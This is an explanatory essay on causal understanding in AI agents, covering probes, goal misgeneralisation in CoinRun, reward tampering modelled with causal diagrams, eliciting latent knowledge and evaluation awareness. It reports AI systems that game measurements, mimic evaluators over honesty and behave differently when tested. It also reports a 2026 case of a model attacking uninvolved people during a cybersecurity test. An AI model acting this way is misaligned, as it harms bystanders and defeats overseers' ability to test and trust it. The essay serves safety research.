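CLadder, the benchmark of stated causal models, includes questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as an imaginary world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested eight language models on 80 of these questions. The models' yes-or-no answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time, which is about chance or worse, and larger models did no better. But a linear probe, trained only on questions that agree with common sense, recovered the right answer from the activations at least 96.9% of the time for every model.

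The method alone doesn't seem to explain the probe's success. The probe scored 30 to 36 percentage points higher than probes trained on shuffled labels, and it still reached about 92% in layers chosen in advance.

It's less clear whether the models use what the probe detects. In one model, removing the relevant direction from the activations eliminated 96% of the difference between its predictions for a causal question and the same question with cause and effect reversed. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. But this test used 30 pairs of commonsense questions, so it doesn't show that the direction matters when the premises are strange. Moving the activations along that direction didn't reliably change the answers. When Ding and Zhang instead copied in the whole state from a matched commonsense question, this corrected 57% of the 42 answers the model had got wrong. But they did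 this in a late layer, where the copied state may already contain the other question's answer.

A model can therefore answer wrongly because it lacks the information or because it doesn't use the information it has. An engineer would try to fix these problems in different ways. But the probe's 97% isn't evidence that the model can answer such questions, because researchers trained the probe and the model has no access to it. On Ylikoski's view of understanding as an ability, information that a model can't use to predict, control or explain anything adds nothing to its understanding. The same would be true of a parcel robot's perfect internal signal for weight if the robot still sorted by colour.

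Ding and Zhang say that "encode" here doesn't mean understanding in the human sense. Their main test also takes the model's next word as its answer. A model that reasons at length first might use the same information, so the gap isn't evidence about what the reasoning models of late 2026 can do.

### When the mapping does the work

Every interchange intervention depends on a mapping between a network's activations and the variables of a causal model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for its task. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, that no layer loses information about the input, that every output can still be reached from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables. It also assumes that the set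 of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.

The proof works because such a mapping can carry out the algorithm itself. If the activations still determine the input, the mapping can recover the input, calculate any variable the algorithm needs, and convert the result back into activations that produce the required output. We could use such a mapping to "find" the total weight in a network that had only memorised the right belt for each case.

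Researchers have found such mappings in experiments. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the network has to name the recipient. With a flexible mapping, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Accuracy with linear mappings followed the model's actual performance much more closely during training.

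The method can still be useful. The flexible mapping failed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the data used to fit it, so researchers can check a mapping by testing it on new inputs. They can also repeat the procedure on an untrained network and limit the mapping's complexity in advance. The Othello results hold up fairly well by these standards, because a linear mapping is enough to read and edit the board. But Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be. With a strict limit, researchers could miss information that a network uses, and even linear mappings sometimes did better than the network, which suggests that they had learned part of the task.

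### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should sort claims about a network's insides by Pearl's three levels and support each claim with evidence from its own level. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

| Evidence | What it supports | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | One can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
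| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal on the prompts tested | This is *the* mechanism of refusal, and it will work against new attacks |
| On one harmful prompt that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that case | It would work on other prompts |

Even a successful intervention may reveal only one of several mechanisms. Suppose a parcel robot has two copies of its "overloaded" signal, and either one is enough to select the strong belt. If we switch on one copy, light parcels go to the strong belt, so that copy is sufficient. If we switch it off, heavy parcels still go there because of the other copy, so it isn't necessary. A researcher who ran only the first test might wrongly conclude that this copy was the robot's only overload signal.

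Joshi and colleagues consider claims at the counterfactual level largely unverifiable without further supervision. That seems too pessimistic for claims about specific edits. An engineer can run a network twice on the same prompt, with and without an edit, and keep everything else identical, whereas nobody can rerun Ted's life without the asbestos. Claims about concepts, such as what the model would have written if it had "recognised the request as harmful", are hard to verify because many different edits could fit that description, and they might have different effects.

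In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. Whether a claim seems too strong depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes", which some researchers use to mean only that a probe succeeded. Joshi and colleagues therefore attribute the problem more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its experiments.

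Findings about a network's insides can also fail to carry over to new inputs. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's stored facts that stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and probes that failed after a distribution shift. This could happen with the parcel robot that calculates except within 3 kg of the 15 kg limit, where it uses colour. If a tester swapped states only between parcels lighter than 12 kg or heavier than 18 kg, the robot would score 100%. To detect the shortcut, the tester would have to include totals close to the limit, in boxes of both colours.

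## Does causal understanding make an agent safe to rely on?

Suppose a depot scores two robots with a counter that records jams on the weak belt. The colour robot predicts jams from the colour of the box and avoids every jam it predicts. The counter robot predicts jams correctly from the weight and the motor's limit, but its goal is to keep the number of *recorded* jams low. Either might put a 20 kg white parcel on the weak belt. The colour robot would do so because it doesn't expect a jam. The counter robot would do so when the counter is broken, because this saves space on the strong belt and the jam won't be recorded. Better information about jams would correct the colour robot but not the counter robot, which already has that information.

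### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on learning the wrong goal uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward. The agent practised for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

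The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent in new conditions keeps its skills but earns little reward because it seems to pursue a different goal. In a *capability failure*, the agent dies or gets stuck. Only the coin earned a reward, so the scoring did not cause the problem.

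The number of coins collected can hide the problem, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it. In a rerun described in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But the amount of variety needed in training depends on the task. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese's possible positions covered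 quite a large region.

An agent can also pursue a real cause of success beyond the point where it helps. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

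### A false belief or a different goal?

An agent that runs past the coin might be aiming for the end of the level, or it might be aiming for reward and wrongly treating the end of the level as the source. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation doesn't distinguish these explanations. It depends on whether an agent's path fits the pursuit of some goal better than a fixed set of responses to what is in front of the agent. In a simple grid, their method gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and about 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost. But an agent that seeks the goal and falsely believes it is still in its old position would take the same path as one that aims for the old position itself.

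They learned more by studying two parts of the network separately. The *actor* chooses the moves, and the *critic*, which guides the actor's training, predicts future reward. In 950 images from the game, the critic predicted much more reward at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Its predictions therefore depended on the end of the level rather than the coin, which was the actual cause of reward. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the actor continued past the wall all 114 times it got there, so it wasn't simply acting on the critic's false prediction. "It moves right" describes the actor better than any claim about what it believes, especially since this agent had no memory and could not be told that only the coin counts.

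More can be learned from agents that accept new information. These interventions would distinguish our two robots:

| Intervention | Colour robot | Counter robot |
|---|---|---|
| Paint a heavy brown box white | Switches it to the weak belt | No change |
| Inform the robot that weight causes jams and colour doesn't | Sorts correctly | No change |
| Ask whether a 20 kg white parcel would jam the weak belt | "No" | "Yes", if it answers honestly |
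| Disconnect the counter and inform the robot | No change | Sends heavy parcels to the weak belt |

Switch points, which we used earlier to recover a robot's causal model, can also separate beliefs from goals. Suppose a robot knows that 95% of supplier A's parcels are heavy, but treats wasted space on the strong belt as three times as bad as a jam. It will then choose the strong belt only if the probability that the parcel is heavy is above 0.75. We tell it that the parcel comes from A with probability q and that otherwise someone has made it light. It switches at q = 0.75/0.95 = 0.79. If we wrongly assume that it treats both mistakes as equally bad, we will calculate 0.5/0.79 = 0.63 and conclude that it thinks only 63% of A's parcels are heavy, mistaking an unusual goal for ignorance.

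To avoid this, we can first tell the robot that someone has made the parcel heavy with probability h and light otherwise. Its answer then doesn't depend on any belief about suppliers. The answer switches at h = 0.75, which shows how the robot weighs the two mistakes, and dividing 0.75 by 0.79 gives the correct 95%. Richens and Everitt's theorem about robust agents doesn't need this step because it assumes that the agent's goal is known.

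Real cases can involve both problems. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. That sounds like a factual mistake, but the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed, so correct information was not enough to stop it. This doesn't prove that the model wanted to harm anyone, since it may not have used that information while working on the task.

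### When the agent can change the measurement

Tom Everitt and colleagues study agents' incentives with *causal influence diagrams*. These are causal diagrams that also mark the agent's decisions and the score that training rewards (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*). An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

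In the depot, one chain of arrows runs from the choice of belt to jams, to the counter's record, and then to the score. If the robot can't affect the counter, it can keep recorded jams low only by avoiding jams. But if it can push a box in front of the counter, a second chain runs from its decision to the counter and then to the record, without passing through jams.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each parcel it sends to the strong belt and 10 for each recorded jam. Out of 1,000 parcels, 500 are heavy, so a robot that sorts correctly loses 500 points. A robot that covers the jam counter and sends everything to the weak belt loses no points but causes 500 jams. It can plan this only if it knows how the counter works. A robot with the same goal but less causal knowledge would probably keep sorting correctly, so better causal knowledge can make the wrong goal more harmful.

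A designer who draws the diagram can see the second chain and remove it, for example by putting the counter out of reach, before the robot finds the trick. But the diagram has to include every way the robot could affect the record. The diagram also describes what would be best for an agent that pursues the score, and the CoinRun agent pursued something else.

### How far can we extrapolate from past behaviour?

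We might try to predict an agent's behaviour by watching it for a long time and assuming that it will continue in the same way, without asking about its goals and beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how well this can work under generous assumptions. The agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment and always makes the decision that is best according to its own model, and we can observe how well it achieves its goal. The task is to predict its decision after an intervention on some variable.

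In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Its records show these results for all patients:

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy blood pressure, recovers | 20% | 40% |
| Healthy blood pressure, doesn't recover | 20% | 0% |
| Unhealthy blood pressure, recovers | 20% | 20% |
| Unhealthy blood pressure, doesn't recover | 40% | 40% |

Treatment 1 is better, since 60% of patients recover instead of 40%. But suppose that all patients now take a second drug that gives them healthy blood pressure. The records don't show how the 60% of patients who used to have unhealthy blood pressure will respond. In one causal model that fits the table, 80% of patients now recover with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. In another that fits equally well, 40% recover with treatment 1 and 80% with treatment 0. We don't know which model the AI has learned, so we can't predict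 which treatment it will choose.

The AI's choice is easier to predict if the new condition was already common in training. Suppose 95% of patients in training had healthy blood pressure. Of those given treatment 1, 90% had healthy blood pressure and recovered, and of those given treatment 0, 40% had healthy blood pressure and didn't recover. If an intervention then gives everyone healthy blood pressure, at least 90% will recover with treatment 1 and at most 60% with treatment 0, so any AI that meets the assumptions will choose treatment 1. Data from several environments can also narrow the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, no amount of past behaviour lets us rule out either choice.

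Uncertainty about the AI's goal makes prediction harder still. With the original table and a known goal, treatment 1's advantage in the AI's model could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. Suppose instead that the AI has its own notion of health, and we know only that health in this sense is present in at least 90% of the cases where a patient recovers. The calculated range then widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If we know nothing about how the AI's goal relates to recovery, the range is from −1 to 1.

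These limits are about extrapolation. If the hospital can safely try the second drug on a few patients first, it can observe what the AI does.

### Can we just ask the agent?

*Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't check. Paul Christiano and colleagues described it in 2021, and Friedl and colleagues have since stated it in terms of causal influence diagrams. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable. In suitable environments, the two coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information, so it seems reasonable to reward truthful answers and hope that the agent becomes honest.

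But training can reward only answers that the evaluator *judges* to be true. Suppose an inspector uses a scale to check a robot's answers to the question "Does this parcel weigh more than 15 kg?" If the scale always works during training, the robot might learn to answer from its own best estimate of the weight, or it might learn to predict what the inspector will conclude. Both policies get full marks. If the scale later sticks at 12 kg, a robot that uses its own estimate will still say that a 20 kg parcel is over 15 kg, while one that predicts the inspector will say it isn't. Knowing how scales work doesn't make a robot more honest, and may just make it better at predicting the inspector.

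Friedl and colleagues call a system that gives the evaluator's answer an *evaluation simulator*. They prove two main results about it:

- Suppose the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other conditions. If the training method has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.

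For example, if the inspector always forgets to subtract a 1 kg tray, a robot gets the best score by calling a 14.5 kg parcel overweight.

The proofs assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes, and that questions are only about the values of variables. For an evaluator that is perfect in training, the result rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. Real training methods favour some solutions over others that score equally well. In CoinRun, training favoured "move right", apparently because it was easier to learn. It isn't known whether honesty is easier to learn than predicting the evaluator, and the answer may vary from case to case. The theorem also doesn't cover training that uses information about the agent's internals, which Friedl and colleagues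 suggest as a possible way forward.

### Tests that the agent recognises

All these methods assume that the agent behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. Suppose an engineer disconnects the counter to see whether the robot still avoids jams. If the robot detects the test and sorts correctly for that reason, the engineer will wrongly conclude that it aims to avoid jams. The test violates condition M2 because it affects the robot's behaviour other than through the counter. The placebo effect can bias a drug trial in the same way.

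If the counter robot recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, it will fail only the other 10%. But it will cause jams every time the counter breaks in ordinary use.

The engineer could stage some tests with the counter still connected, as a counterpart to the dummy pill. Comparing the robot's behaviour in these tests with its ordinary behaviour would show how being tested affects it. But if the robot sorts perfectly whenever it recognises a test, it will do equally well with the counter connected or disconnected, and the engineer will still not know what disconnecting the counter does in ordinary use. It would be better to disconnect the counter without warning on a few randomly chosen shifts, with someone ready to clear the belt.

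Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reports that they sometimes behave differently when they suspect a test. On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published results from an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. According to a news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation.

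That figure doesn't show how often the model changed its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that a model can notice a test without acting differently because of it. A model that always noticed tests but never changed its behaviour would cause no problem for testers. In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because we need to know both to correct a test result.

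More realistic tests are a partial solution. AISI built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, which substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also separately tests whether models can distinguish such simulations from real use. Another option is to monitor agents while they do real work. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

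### What people could do with an agent's causal model

An agent's causal model could also make the agent safer, because people could inspect the model. If engineers recovered a model in which box colour causes jams, they could correct the robot before anyone repainted a box. If they also knew the robot's goal, they could calculate its choices in conditions too dangerous to test. Knowing which causal model the medical AI had learned would remove the uncertainty about its choice of treatment.

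We can also use a causal model to define concepts that are hard to define from behaviour. Bellot and colleagues use a common definition of *harm*, in which a decision harms someone if they would have been better off under some default decision. If treatment 0 is the default, treatment 1 harms the patients who would have recovered only with treatment 0. Since 40% recover with treatment 0 and 60% with treatment 1, the share of patients harmed could be anything from 0 to 40%. An observer can't tell where in this range the AI's estimate lies, but someone with the AI's full causal model could calculate that estimate. In the model that Bellot and colleagues use as the true one, the share harmed is 20%.

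Some questions about *fairness* depend even more on having the model. On one definition, a decision is fair to a person if the expected result would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any observed behaviour is compatible both with the AI believing its decisions are fair in this sense and with it believing they are far from fair. Harm and fairness, on these definitions, both depend on what would have happened to particular people. Methods based on an agent's choices usually recover only the probabilities of outcomes under each intervention, which isn't enough to settle such questions.

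*Intent* can also be defined with a what-if question. Suppose a robot puts a 20 kg parcel on the weak belt and causes a jam. To decide whether it intended the jam, we ask what it would have done if the belt had been certain to jam whatever the robot did. If it was trying to set off the jam alarm, it would have had no reason to use the weak belt, so it intended the jam. If it used the weak belt because the strong one was full, it would have made the same choice, so the jam was a side effect. To answer the question, we need to know the robot's goal as well as its model of the belts.
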